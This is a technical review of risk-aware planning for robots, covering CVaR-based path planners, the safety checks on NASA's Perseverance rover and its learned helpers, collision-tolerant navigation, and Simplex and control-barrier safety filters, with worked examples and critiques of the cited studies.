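A planner that compares routes by their worst outcomes chooses the paved loop. Wang and Chapman consider this kind of planning suitable when engineers know the limits of what can go wrong, those limits do not change, and the resulting behaviour is not too cautious to be useful. They credit it with great success in aerospace. In a muddy yard, however, the robot could break down for good on any of the three routes, so all three have the same worst case. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of tail-risk methods by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a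 rescue robot in rubble that finds no acceptable path because every path carries some risk.

The average of the two slowest crossings is 16.5 minutes through the mud, 10 along the fence and 11 on the loop. By this measure the robot should follow the fence, which does not come first in either of the other rankings.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Let X be the cost of a route and β the worst share that the designer cares about, here 20%. The value at risk (VaR) is the cutoff where that worst share begins:

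VaR = the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ 1 − β.

The muddy route has a VaR of 3 minutes, because eight crossings in ten take 3 minutes or less. It ranks first by VaR, and would still rank first if its slowest crossing took 20 hours, because VaR doesn't depend on how long the crossings beyond the cutoff take.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the outcomes beyond the cutoff. Its usual formula looks odd at first:

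CVaR = the minimum over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / β }.

The formula can be read as a booking problem. A dispatcher reserves z minutes for the crossing. Each reserved minute adds 1 to the total, and each minute of overrun adds 1/β, or 5. Reserving one more minute adds 1 and removes an average of 5 times the chance of an overrun, so it lowers the total as long as that chance is above 20%. The best reservation is therefore the VaR. For the mud, reserving 3 minutes leaves overruns of 10 and 17 minutes in two crossings out of ten, or an average of 2.7 minutes across all ten, so the total is 3 + 5 × 2.7 = 16.5. The formula is popular with programmers because an optimiser can search for the route and z at the same time.

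CVaR equals the plain average when β is 100% and approaches the worst case as β shrinks. In the example, the loop is the best route when β is 10%, the fence when it is 20% to 60%, and the mud when it is 70% or more. The designer has to choose β, since the mathematics does not determine it.

The notation is easy to misread because papers define the number differently. Akella and colleagues use β for the worst share, as this report does, so a small number means caution. Other researchers give the share of outcomes below the cutoff, so 0.9 means averaging the worst 10%. The letter used doesn't identify the convention either, because *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses α for the worst share. An engineer who copies a setting from one paper into code that uses the other convention could get a planner far less cautious than intended.

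Many planners use a chance constraint instead, which caps the probability of a bad event. Requiring "at most a 20% chance of taking more than 10 minutes" is the same as requiring a VaR of 10 minutes or less. The muddy route barely meets this requirement. If the designer requires a CVaR of 10 minutes or less, the muddy route fails and the fence route passes. The CVaR limit is stricter, because any route that meets it also meets the chance constraint. A chance constraint works well when the bad event is always equally severe, such as losing the robot for good. When some failures are much worse than others, it still treats a scratched bumper the same as a broken axle.

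### How RA-RRT* builds a route

The Maryland group's risk-averse planner, RA-RRT*, ranks the segments of a route by their CVaR. Enwerem, Noorani and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stochastic Shortest-Path Planning via Risk-Sensitive Incremental Sampling*, adapted it from RRT*, a standard method that grows a tree of short straight segments outwards from the robot until a branch reaches the goal. The planner knows where the obstacles are. What it doesn't know is how long each segment will turn out to be:

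L = c + noise,

where c is the straight-line distance and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The risk in this model is therefore a longer trip than planned. Collisions don't come into it, except that no segment may cross an obstacle.

Each round of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick a random point in the free space.
2. Find the closest node already in the tree and step from it towards the random point. The end of the step is the new node.
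3. If the straight line to the new node is clear, collect a fixed number of its nearest neighbours in the tree within a set radius.
4. For each neighbour, draw random lengths for the segment that would join it to the new node, and compute their CVaR.
5. Join the new node to the neighbour with the lowest CVaR, provided the segment clears every obstacle by the robot's radius.
6. Check whether any nearby node would have a shorter way back to the start through the new node, and reconnect it if so.

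If the tree has not reached the goal after a set number of rounds, the planner reports failure.

Enwerem and colleagues tested this in a simulated flat world with five round obstacles and a sixth made of three overlapping circles. They ran the ordinary RRT* and three versions of RA-RRT*, set to levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 50 times each at four noise levels. The ordinary planner failed to find a route in 26 of its 200 runs, while the RA-RRT* versions failed in 12, 12 and 13 of theirs, respectively. At the highest noise level, the three versions' routes averaged between 5.25 and 5.34 metres, compared with 5.41 for the ordinary planner.

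RA-RRT* took about a quarter of a second per route, roughly 17 times as long as RRT*. Enwerem and colleagues call the increase marginal because both algorithms' computing times scale in nearly the same way with the number of rounds. That is true, but comparisons of scaling leave out constant factors, and 17 is a large one. A robot driving at 2 metres per second covers half a metre while RA-RRT* computes a route, though the delay hardly matters for a robot that replans once a minute.

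The drop from 26 failures to 12 is hard to attribute to chance, but attention to the tail probably didn't cause it. Enwerem and colleagues define their level as the cutoff where the tail begins, so level 0.1 averages the worst 90% of outcomes. That is nearly the plain average, yet this version failed as rarely as the most cautious one. The ordinary planner also didn't fail more as the noise rose, and its worst result, 8 failures in 50, came at the lowest noise level. The more likely cause is step 3, which connects to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, because the ordinary planner doesn't do this. Enwerem and colleagues note that without noise their algorithm is essentially an existing nearest-neighbour version of RRT*. Also testing that version would have separated the effect of step 3 from the effect of attention to the tail.

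### Adding up the tails

The mathematics behind RA-RRT* has a related problem. Enwerem and colleagues score a whole route by adding up the CVaRs of its segments, and they state that this sum equals the route's CVaR when the segments are independent. But CVaRs, unlike averages, generally don't add up this way.

If a route has two puddles, each with a 4% chance of trapping the robot for 100 minutes, its CVaR over the worst 5% of crossings is about 103 minutes. Nearly all of those crossings involve a single delay, because both puddles trap the robot on only one crossing in 625. Each puddle alone has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80 minutes, so adding the two overstates the route's CVaR as 160 minutes.

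In general,

CVaR(X + Y) ≤ CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y),

with equality when the bad outcomes always arrive together, as they might if one rainstorm softened every stretch of ground. Independent segments are the case in which the sum overshoots. (VaR lacks even this inequality. Each puddle alone has a VaR of zero at this level, since it leaves the robot alone 96% of the time, but the two together have a VaR of 100 minutes. Akella and colleagues give this failing as a reason for caution about VaR when risks need a joint assessment.)

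For normal noise the size of the error has a simple form. The CVaR of one segment is c + κσ, where

κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − β)) / β,

φ is the bell curve's height, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the curve. For the worst 10%, κ is about 1.75. The noise on N independent segments partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is σ√N, not σN. The two scores are

sum of the segments' CVaRs: Σc + κσN

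true CVaR of the route: Σc + κσ√N.

The sum thus overstates the allowance for bad luck by a factor of √N. With ten one-metre segments and σ = 0.1 metres, it gives 11.75 metres instead of the correct 10.55. The larger figure applies to a trip on which all ten segments fall in their own worst tenth, which happens once in ten billion trips.

Overstating a risk can change the choice of route. Suppose the alternative is 11 metres long and has two segments, with the same noise per segment. Its summed score is 11.35 metres, which ranks it ahead of the ten-segment route, even though its true CVaR is 11.25 metres and the ten-segment route's is 10.55. The sum also depends on how finely the planner divides a path. If it divides the same path into 40 segments instead of ten and the total uncertainty stays the same, the allowance doubles.

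The sum can be defended because a tree planner needs a score that it can extend one segment at a time. The true CVaR doesn't allow that, because the effect of an extra segment depends on how much noise the route already contains. For independent segments, the sum equals the result of applying CVaR afresh at every step to everything still ahead. This is a legitimate and very cautious measure, but it differs from the average length of the worst 10% of trips.

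The distinction can have little effect in the published simulations, because every segment in a given run has the same noise. κσ is therefore the same for every segment, and the score reduces to the route's length plus a constant for each segment. In step 5, the neighbour with the lowest CVaR is the nearest one at any risk level, apart from random sampling errors. This would explain why the three versions failed equally often. CVaR could improve the routes in a world where σ is large on mud and small on concrete, because the planner could then avoid the mud.

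Enwerem and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that the best route exceeds a given length. The bound relies on Markov's inequality, so it can be no lower than the average length divided by the limit. For a route that averages 5.3 metres and a limit of 10 metres, the bound is at least 53%. With ten segments at the highest noise level, the chance calculated directly from the normal model is about 0.15%.

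### Taking risks for science

In RA-RRT*, a risky segment has no compensating advantage. For a planetary rover, however, the steep and sandy places that might trap it can also be the ones geologists want to see. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* recounts how NASA's Spirit rover drove into soft sand on 1 May 2009, after five years on Mars, and never got out.

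In *An Approach to Science and Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Exploration*, Candela and Wettergreen (2022) describe a planner they built at Carnegie Mellon University that quantifies both risk and scientific gain. A probabilistic model estimates the risk by predicting how much the wheels will slip, given the shape of the ground and the type of material. The planner uses information theory to measure the gain, which, according to Innovations Report's *Balancing risk and reward in planetary exploration*, depends on how certain the rover's identification of the minerals is. The rover can move on once the minerals are identified with confidence, but until then another measurement in the same place is worth more.

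Such uncertainty is usually measured in bits. A rover that assigns equal probability to two minerals has one bit of uncertainty, and one that assigns 95% to one of them has about 0.29 bits. A measurement that would settle the question therefore provides more than three times as much information in the first case.

The planner then looks for paths that raise the science return while keeping the slip risk within a limit. With a limit, mission scientists don't have to state a rover's value in bits, but the limit still implies one. Suppose a rover has 200 days of work ahead, and a trip through loose sand would yield one extra day's worth of science. The trip is worthwhile on average if it adds less than 1 in 200, or 0.5%, to the chance of losing the rover. When only 20 days remain, the same trip justifies a 5% risk. A fixed limit will therefore be too loose at the start of the mission or too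 strict at the end.

If only one kind of disaster is possible, using CVaR in this calculation would have the same effect as counting that disaster as a larger loss. Suppose the disaster is losing a rover worth V, and its probability p is smaller than β. The average loss is then pV and the CVaR is pV/β. A planner that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes (β = 0.1) therefore behaves like one that uses averages and values the rover ten times as highly.

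Candela and Wettergreen tested the planner by sending a simulated rover across real Mars surface data at various levels of risk. Candela said that even the high-risk simulations left plenty of areas to explore and produced interesting discoveries. This is an encouraging sign that the planner can find targets, but mission planners would also want to know how much science each additional percentage point of risk adds. The slip model matters just as much, because if it underestimates slip, the rover will exceed its limit without any sign of it.

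Another robot can reduce that uncertainty by going first. *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) describes legged robots that measure soil strength as they walk, and turns their measurements into risk maps for wheeled rovers carrying the heavier instruments. The rovers can then reach more scientific targets, because some ground that looked doubtful is firm. This requires a second robot, which could get stuck itself.

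### When a collision is cheap enough

A robot may also save time by hitting something. Most planners treat every obstacle as forbidden, so they will send a sturdy farm robot on a long detour around a clump of grass. Kara (2025), in *Decision-Making and Risk-Aware Navigation in Mobile Robotics*, a doctoral dissertation from AGH University in Kraków, proposes comparing two costs instead:

cost of avoiding = J(new path) − J(old path)

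cost of driving through = D(obstacle).

J is the time, distance or energy that a path takes, and D is the damage that a learned model predicts. The robot takes the detour when the detour has the smaller total. This applies the break-even rule to one obstacle at a time. To put time, energy and damage on one scale, Kara divides each by its largest plausible value and takes a weighted sum, where the weights again determine how much failure counts.

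Elsewhere the dissertation describes a different rule, in which the robot drives through whenever the predicted damage is below a fixed threshold and plans a detour only when it is above. Kara's 2026 summary, also titled *Decision-Making and Risk-Aware Navigation in Mobile Robotics*, gives the threshold a central role. The two rules can lead to different choices. If a bump would cost €1 and a detour 10 cents, the robot would take the detour if it compared the costs, but would drive into the obstacle if it used a €5 threshold. Comparing the costs is the better rule because it avoids even a cheap collision when the detour costs less.

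Kara trained the damage model on synthetic collisions, which he derived from two public collections of robot sensor recordings. Neither collection labels collisions, so he looked for jolts and sudden changes of speed that resembled impacts, then calculated features such as impact force from physical approximations. A linear regression on the resulting records explains 91% of the variation in the damage score. But the score is also synthetic, so the 91% measures how well the regression recovers Kara's assumptions and is little evidence of how well it predicts real damage. In the dissertation's sample records, the impact speeds are 13 to 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. In the simplest navigation tests, the robots average a little under 1 metre per second, and an impact at that speed would have less than a two-hundredth of the energy.

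Kara tested the decisions in simulations of increasing difficulty. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without exceeding a limit on total damage. The success rate was 98.5% in simple scenes, 93.2% in denser ones with corridors and 86.7% in narrow multi-room layouts, where the average damage score was almost five times that in the simple scenes. Kara reports that in the hardest layouts the robots finished sooner than robots that always avoid obstacles. The result tables include no figures for such robots, so the time saved per collision, which a designer needs to know, remains unknown.

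The underlying route planner was also chosen with average results in mind. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of candidate routes together, produced the shortest paths, at 752 pixels against 815 for the older A* method. But it succeeded in only 80% of the benchmark tests, while A* succeeded in all of them.

The idea is sound where a robot can be sure what it is about to hit. The difficulty is that D covers harm to the robot or its mission, while the worst consequence of driving through a bush may be that somebody is behind it. Let q be the chance that the obstacle hides something serious, and K the cost of hitting that. Driving through pays only if

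cost of avoiding > D + qK.

If a detour costs 20 cents, a scratch costs 5 cents and an injury is valued at €1 million, q has to be below about one in seven million. No camera-based classifier has been shown to be that reliable. Kara's design falls back on avoidance when the model is too uncertain, which helps only if the model becomes more uncertain when it misjudges a bush. For now, allowing collisions makes most sense where people cannot enter, or at speeds too low to hurt anyone.

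### Tail risk on real robots

Tail-risk planning has been used outside simulation, as in Akella and colleagues' case studies of robots exploring underground. Newer work mostly uses it to connect a learned part to a model-based one. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), for example, a learned model predicts a distribution of risk for a piece of terrain, and a model-based planner combines the distribution's CVaR with the cost of reaching the goal. The planner can then avoid terrain where the prediction is uncertain, even if the best estimate is that the terrain is safe.

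In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) tested a planner of this kind on a real vehicle, a small Leo rover on loose, grainy ground. A neural network learns how the rover's motion differs from a simple model's predictions. The team compares the network's output with motion-capture measurements to estimate a range for its errors at the 95% level. The planner grows a tree of possible routes, simulates the rover following each branch under many errors from that range, and adds up how badly the worst share of these runs intrudes on the safety margins. Each margin is κσ from the earlier formula, where σ is now the uncertainty in an obstacle's edge. If σ is 10 centimetres and β is 10%, the margin around each obstacle is about 17.5 centimetres. A second program then smooths the chosen route.

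Without the risk term, the tree planner went straight between two obstacles with very uncertain edges, and the team computed a joint collision risk of 0.94. Smoothing lowered this only to 0.29 because it can bend a route but cannot move it to the other side of an obstacle. With the risk term, the route passed near obstacles whose edges were better known, and the final risk was 0.006. The control effort was almost the same, 18.4 units against 18.6, so avoiding risk added no significant effort in this scene. It would add more where the only safe way round is long.

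The 0.94 comes from a formula that scores each point of the route between 0 and 1, based on its distance from the obstacles and an uncertainty the user sets, and then combines the scores as if they were independent probabilities. It isn't really a probability of collision, although Kelkar and colleagues write that a crash was almost certain. A route with a steady score of 0.01 would have a joint risk of 39% if the planner checked 50 points along it and 63% if it checked 100. The joint risk of the same route therefore rises when the planner checks more points, much as the RA-RRT* sum grows when the planner cuts a path into smaller pieces. The figures can be used to rank two routes with the same number of points, but not in a break-even rule.

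The real rover followed the planned path with a root-mean-square error of 6 centimetres, even though its wheels slipped. It got its position from motion-capture cameras, which no rover has on the Moon. The test shows that a small rover can drive such a route accurately, but it didn't include a count of collisions with and without the risk term.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports collision rates for a learned controller that steers a small TurtleBot3 using a laser scanner. In a simulated ten-metre arena, the robot collided in 12% of runs when training used a CVaR level of 0.1, in 10% at 0.5 and in 1.7% at 0.9, the most cautious setting. Success rose from 86% to 98.3%, but almost every run ended in either success or a collision, so fewer collisions automatically meant more successes. Any drawback of the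 added caution would show up as slower driving, which the comparison doesn't cover. The team also tried the controller on a physical robot.

All these planners calculate the tail from futures that their own models generate. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles, is unusually explicit about this and does not claim that the robot will be safe in the real environment when the model is wrong. The number of samples also limits the calculation, because a planner that simulates a thousand futures and averages the worst 1% uses only ten of them. More samples would fix that, but they would not help if the detector had missed a crate, because the crate would be absent from every simulated future.

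## Learned proposals checked by a physical model

Designers often want the speed or skill of a learned part without having to trust it. They can let that part only propose actions and have a model-based part test each proposal before the robot acts. If the test is right, a bad proposal wastes some computing time but the robot never acts on it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked out this design in detail for the Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021.

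### How ACE checks a position

Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, so its planner has to be cautious. In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) accept a check that sometimes rejects a safe path, but not one that approves an unsafe path. Too many false rejections are still a problem, because the rover then takes a winding route or finds no route at all.

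GESTALT, the planner on the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. The rover would therefore never straddle a rock, even one low enough to pass under its belly. The planner often failed to find a path where rocks covered 10% of the ground, and images from orbit suggested that rocks covered up to 15–20% of Jezero.

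The replacement check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), considers where the wheels would stand. For a given position and heading, it works as follows.

1. Draw a box on the ground for each wheel, big enough to contain every spot the wheel might touch.
2. Find the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. From the geometry of the suspension, calculate the worst tilt, the worst suspension angles and the smallest gap under the belly that those heights allow.
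4. Reject the position if any of these worst cases breaks a limit.

A simplified vehicle with one wheel on each side, 2 metres apart, shows why ACE can reject safe positions. Suppose the ground in the left box lies between 0 and 10 centimetres high, and in the right box between 0 and 30. The worst tilt has the left wheel at 0 and the right at 30, which gives arcsin(0.30/2), or 8.6 degrees. If the wheels would settle at 5 and 20 centimetres, the true tilt is only 4.3 degrees, but ACE would still reject the position if the limit were 8 degrees. Calculating exactly where the wheels settle would avoid this, but it takes repeated approximation, which is too slow for the rover's processor.

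### How ENav chooses a path

The planner that calls ACE is Enhanced AutoNav (ENav). *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes its cycle. A pair of cameras measures the ground ahead, and ENav stores the result as a height map, a grid in which each cell holds the average height of the points measured there. ENav then lays out 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths. Each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (one of which is no turn), followed by two three-metre arcs, each with 11 options.

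ENav sorts these paths by estimated travel time and ground roughness, then runs ACE every 25 centimetres along each path, starting from the top of the list. Once a path passes, ENav keeps testing others until it has made about 275 checks, in case one is better. It picks the best path that passed, and the rover drives the first metre while ENav starts again with new pictures.

Each check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor, and a six-metre path needs 24 of them. Testing every path on the list would take about 22,000 checks and more than three minutes. If the paths at the top of the list all fail, the rover finishes driving its current metre before ENav has found a path for the next one, and it has to stop. JPL's engineers call this overthinking. It slows the drive and wears the wheels and brakes.

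### A network that sorts the list

A better order would save most of those checks. In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) added a neural network used only to improve the order. They trained it on 9,500 height maps from simulated terrain, labeled by running ACE at eight headings in every cell. Given a new map, the network estimates the probability that ACE would reject each cell at each heading. ENav adds these estimates to the paths' scores and sorts the list, and ACE tests the paths in the new order until one passes.

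On maps held back from training, the network matched ACE about 95% of the time. That is far too low for deciding whether a path is safe. Each path has 24 positions, so if mistakes were independent, the network would get at least one wrong on 71% of paths. But 95% is plenty for sorting paths. If the network mistakes safe ground for dangerous, a good path moves down the list. If it makes the opposite mistake, ACE takes a few hundredths of a second to reject the path.

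### The 1,500-terrain simulation

Daftry and colleagues compared the two planners in JPL's simulator on 1,500 terrains outside the training set. On benign terrain, with slopes up to 15 degrees and rocks covering at most 7% of the surface, both planners reached the goal in nearly every run. The table gives the results for complex terrain, which was steeper or rockier. "No minimum" means that the planner took the first path that passed ACE, without continuing to 275 checks.

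| Planner | Reached goal | Extra distance driven | Checks per cycle | Cycles with overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENav | 69.9% | 25.4% | 377 | 20% |
| MLNav | 72.5% | 20.4% | 283 | 7.1% |
| ENav, no minimum | 69.0% | 22.1% | 216 | 19% |
| MLNav, no minimum | 69.3% | 19.5% | 90 | 6.5% |
| MLNav, no minimum, richer paths | 78.8% | 17.6% | 317 | 12.6% |

The rise in success from 69.9% to 72.5% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the network got the rover to more goals. Routes were shorter, though, and there was far less overthinking. The network sorts paths better than the fall from 377 checks to 283 suggests, because the planner makes at least about 275 checks whatever the order. Without that minimum, ENav needs 216 checks and MLNav needs 90, which is fewer than it takes to check four full paths.

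The team then used the spare computation to consider a larger set of 12,705 paths, each combining arcs of 1, 2 and 3 metres in sequence. This was more than seven times the original number. Success rose to 78.8%, a statistically significant gain over ENav, and the planner still made fewer checks than ENav had with the original list. But the team did not run ENav with the larger set, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gain came from the network and how much from having more paths to choose from.

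Success fell to 59.9% when Daftry and colleagues looked further ahead by adding a third three-metre arc. They suspect that errors in the stereo measurements and in predicted slip are too large at nine metres.

Cutting the checks from 377 to 90 saves an estimated 3.4 seconds per cycle, at 12 milliseconds a check. The network takes an eighth of a second to run, but on a graphics computer much newer than the rover's processor.

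### Two Mars drives, replayed

The team also rebuilt the terrain from two of Perseverance's 2021 drives in the simulator and ran both planners across it. ENav averaged 284 checks per cycle on the first drive and 271 on the second, while MLNav averaged 43 and 28. The team had trained the network only on synthetic terrain, so these results are good evidence that it also works among real Martian rocks.

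The fall in checks on the Mars drives is poor evidence of how many checks the network saves. MLNav ran without the minimum of 275 checks, while ENav's averages suggest that it kept that minimum. Both drives crossed ground that counts as benign. On benign ground in the large simulation, dropping the minimum cut ENav's checks from 275 to 74 without any learning, and adding the network cut them further to 39. Most of the fall on the Mars drives therefore probably comes from dropping the minimum. Both planners found similar routes, as expected on ground that ENav had already crossed on Mars.

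### What the guarantee depends on

No simulated run broke a safety constraint. The runs that failed either timed out or ended because the planner found no path. Daftry and colleagues call this their most significant result, and it shows that the network didn't weaken the check. It is weaker evidence of safety on Mars, since the terrain, camera images and wheel slip all came from JPL's own models.

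ACE's only information about the ground comes from the height map. If a narrow, sharp stone shares a cell with flat ground, averaging the heights in that cell can make the stone look lower than it is. Otsu and colleagues warn that the height limits for each wheel have to allow for errors in perception, and in some places for wheels slipping and sinking. If the allowance is too small, ACE can classify an unsafe position as safe.

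ACE also tests positions along the planned path, but a rover that slides sideways is no longer on that path. Abcouwer and colleagues suspect that ENav sometimes sends the rover into a narrow safe gap that disappears once the wheels slip, so the rover has to back out. The network's estimates are smoother and tend to steer the rover away from such gaps, which may be why the routes planned with the network were shorter.

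ACE cannot detect hazards that don't show in the shape of the terrain. NASA explains that the rover's navigation detects large rocks and steep slopes well but does not detect sand, so planners on Earth mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. The planners can also misjudge the ground. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hillside called Summerland Trail, with a slope of 15 to 20 degrees, that the team had expected to be simple. The soil gave so little grip that repeated drives stopped on a slip fault, even after the team raised the limits. The rover got up the hill by driving backwards across the slope towards firmer, rockier ground. At another site the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there.

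Those slip faults come from a second model-based check, which compares wheel and camera measurements while the rover moves:

slip = (difference between the wheel and camera position estimates) / (distance the wheels turned).

If the wheels turn through 10 metres and the cameras show 4 metres of progress in the same direction, slip is 0.6. The check works only when the cameras have something to track. On one 75-metre stretch of bland ground, camera tracking failed 34 times, 42% of all its failures in the mission up to December 2025. The planners switched off the usual fault response there and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to the rover's mechanical specification, it can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

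Engineers are now trying to get slip into the plan before the rover reaches the sand. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a network on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's drives to predict slip from pictures of the ground. For each spot it estimates a low, a middle and a high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), and the team scores the spot by

max(high − low, middle).

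If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.6, although the best guess is only 0.2. Ground where the network's estimates are uncertain therefore counts as bad. This matters because the rover's drivers have kept it off the worst sand, so the training data contain few examples of heavy slip. On a test rover on Earth, the team combined these scores with ENav's map of tilt and roughness and left the path search unchanged.

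Besides sorting, a learned part used like this can make the planner avoid ground that looks fine geometrically. If it does so wrongly, the robot takes a detour. Wrongly accepting rough ground is more serious. Chiu and colleagues average the learned score with the geometric ones before applying a threshold, so a low learned score could in principle make rough ground look better. A designer who wants the network only to add caution could take the larger of the two scores instead.

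### Perseverance's driving record

NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October Perseverance passed the record for distance driven on another world. It had driven 45.22 kilometres, against Opportunity's 45.16, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The original mission called for about 20. Perseverance set the record using ENav and ACE, not MLNav, which Daftry and colleagues tested only in simulation.

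collectSPACE gives the share of that distance driven with the navigation system assessing the terrain as more than 90%, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, but their breakdown up to December 2025 is more informative:

| Driving mode | Share of distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way round obstacles | 75.3% | 92.7 m/h |
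| Follows the path from Earth, stops at obstacles | 0.6% | 91.3 m/h |
| Follows the path from Earth regardless | 23.4% | 82.5 m/h |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the 90% includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but followed its instructions regardless of what the map showed. The onboard check could stop or redirect the rover on only about 76% of the distance, so that is the relevant figure for judging how much the check has protected the rover.

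The speeds are a rare measurement of how much checking slows a working robot, and here it doesn't seem to slow it at all. The rover was 12% faster when it chose its own way. It has a second processor for images and plans the next metre while driving the current one. The comparison isn't a fair trial, because people choose the mode and may keep the unchecked one for awkward places. At 92.7 metres an hour, the rover takes 39 seconds to drive a metre, so the 3.4 seconds of computation that MLNav saves help mainly when the rover would otherwise have had to stop and wait.

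### A large model plans the route

In December 2025 a much larger learned model was used one step earlier in the process. People on Earth normally plan a drive by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports two drives for which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, chose the waypoints instead. It analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

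Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Their stated purpose was to make sure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Compatible commands can still send the rover over unsafe ground, and a simulation can detect that only as well as its map allows. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the onboard planner, ENav, still compared possible paths on Mars and chose its own route between waypoints. A waypoint on the wrong side of a boulder would probably have led to a detour, but one beyond a patch of soft sand would have been more dangerous, because neither Claude nor ENav can test the ground before the rover drives on it.

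Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such a model makes mistakes. To decide whether to rely on it, the mission team would need to know how many of its routes the checks or the engineers reject, and how much time it saves the planners after subtracting the time they spend reviewing its work.

### Switching to a backup controller

Perseverance can spend seconds planning, and it can stand still if it finds no path. A robot moving among people has to choose its actions many times a second, and it may have no list of alternatives to try. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, gives such a robot a second controller as a backup. The main controller may be learned and as complicated as its designers like, but the backup is simple enough to analyse fully. A small program monitors the robot and switches to the backup before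 the robot reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

Choosing when to switch is hard. A robot driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second squared, needs v²/(2a) = 2²/2 = 2 metres to stop. But the program can switch only every tenth of a second, and the learned controller might accelerate in between. If it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the robot covers 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 metres per second, from which it needs another 2.205 metres to stop. The program therefore has to switch when the wall is 2.41 metres away. If it could switch only every half second, it would have to do so at 4.25 metres.

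Designers who use Simplex can retrain their networks without invalidating the safety argument, because the argument covers the backup, the switching rule and the range of commands that the learned controller can send. It assumes that the program knows where the wall is and that the backup brings the robot to a safe state. A delivery cart can brake and wait, but a humanoid on a staircase will fall if its motors stop, so its backup has to keep it balanced. Such a controller is much harder to prove correct.

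### Correcting the command

Switching is abrupt. The learned controller has full freedom until the last moment and then none. A safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires, and engineers often build it on a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands for which

**dh/dt ≥ −αh,**

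where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the robot may approach the edge quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks with it, and at zero h may not fall any further. A robot that starts safe and always obeys the inequality stays safe. Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal, so a safe proposal passes through unchanged.

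For the robot facing the wall, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, and a the strongest braking available. The designer wants at least half a metre left over after stopping, so

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a).

If u is the acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Suppose v is 2 metres per second, and a and α are both 1. At 6.5 metres from the wall, h is 4 and the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. At 4.5 metres, h is 2 and the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 3.5 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 2.5 metres, where h is zero, it must brake at full strength. A larger α would let it keep its speed for longer and brake harder later.

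The formula never requires more than full braking, so the robot can always follow it if the brakes are as strong as modelled. On a wet floor they may not be. The formula is also valid only if the wall stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3 metres in the two seconds the robot takes to stop, so h has to subtract those 3 metres too. The robot then needs 5.5 metres of clear space at full speed instead of 2.5. Like a collision checker, the filter fails if the person isn't detected, because d is then the distance to whatever is behind them.

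### What a safety margin costs in speed

Suppose a robot can detect obstacles only within 2.5 metres, because it works among shelves with blind corners. It has to be able to stop within that distance at all times. If the measured distance may be too long by as much as ε, the filter subtracts ε from h, and the top speed becomes

v = √(2a(2.5 − 0.5 − ε)).

| Assumed error ε | Top speed | Time to drive 100 m |
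|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.00 m/s | 50 s |
| 0.5 m | 1.73 m/s | 58 s |
| 1.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 71 s |
| 1.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 100 s |

Each extra half metre adds more time than the one before, and at 2 metres the robot doesn't move at all. Doubling an error estimate to be safe may therefore take away a little of the robot's speed or most of it, depending on how much room was left.

The break-even rule can put a price on the trade. Suppose that without an allowance the robot makes 40 deliveries an hour, each worth €1, and fails on 2% of them. With ε at half a metre it makes about 35 and fails on 0.5%. If a failure costs c, the two versions earn the same when

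40[1 − 0.02(1 + c)] = 35[1 − 0.005(1 + c)],

which gives c = €7. If failures cost more than that, the slower robot is the better one. The failure rates are invented, and a designer would have to measure both.

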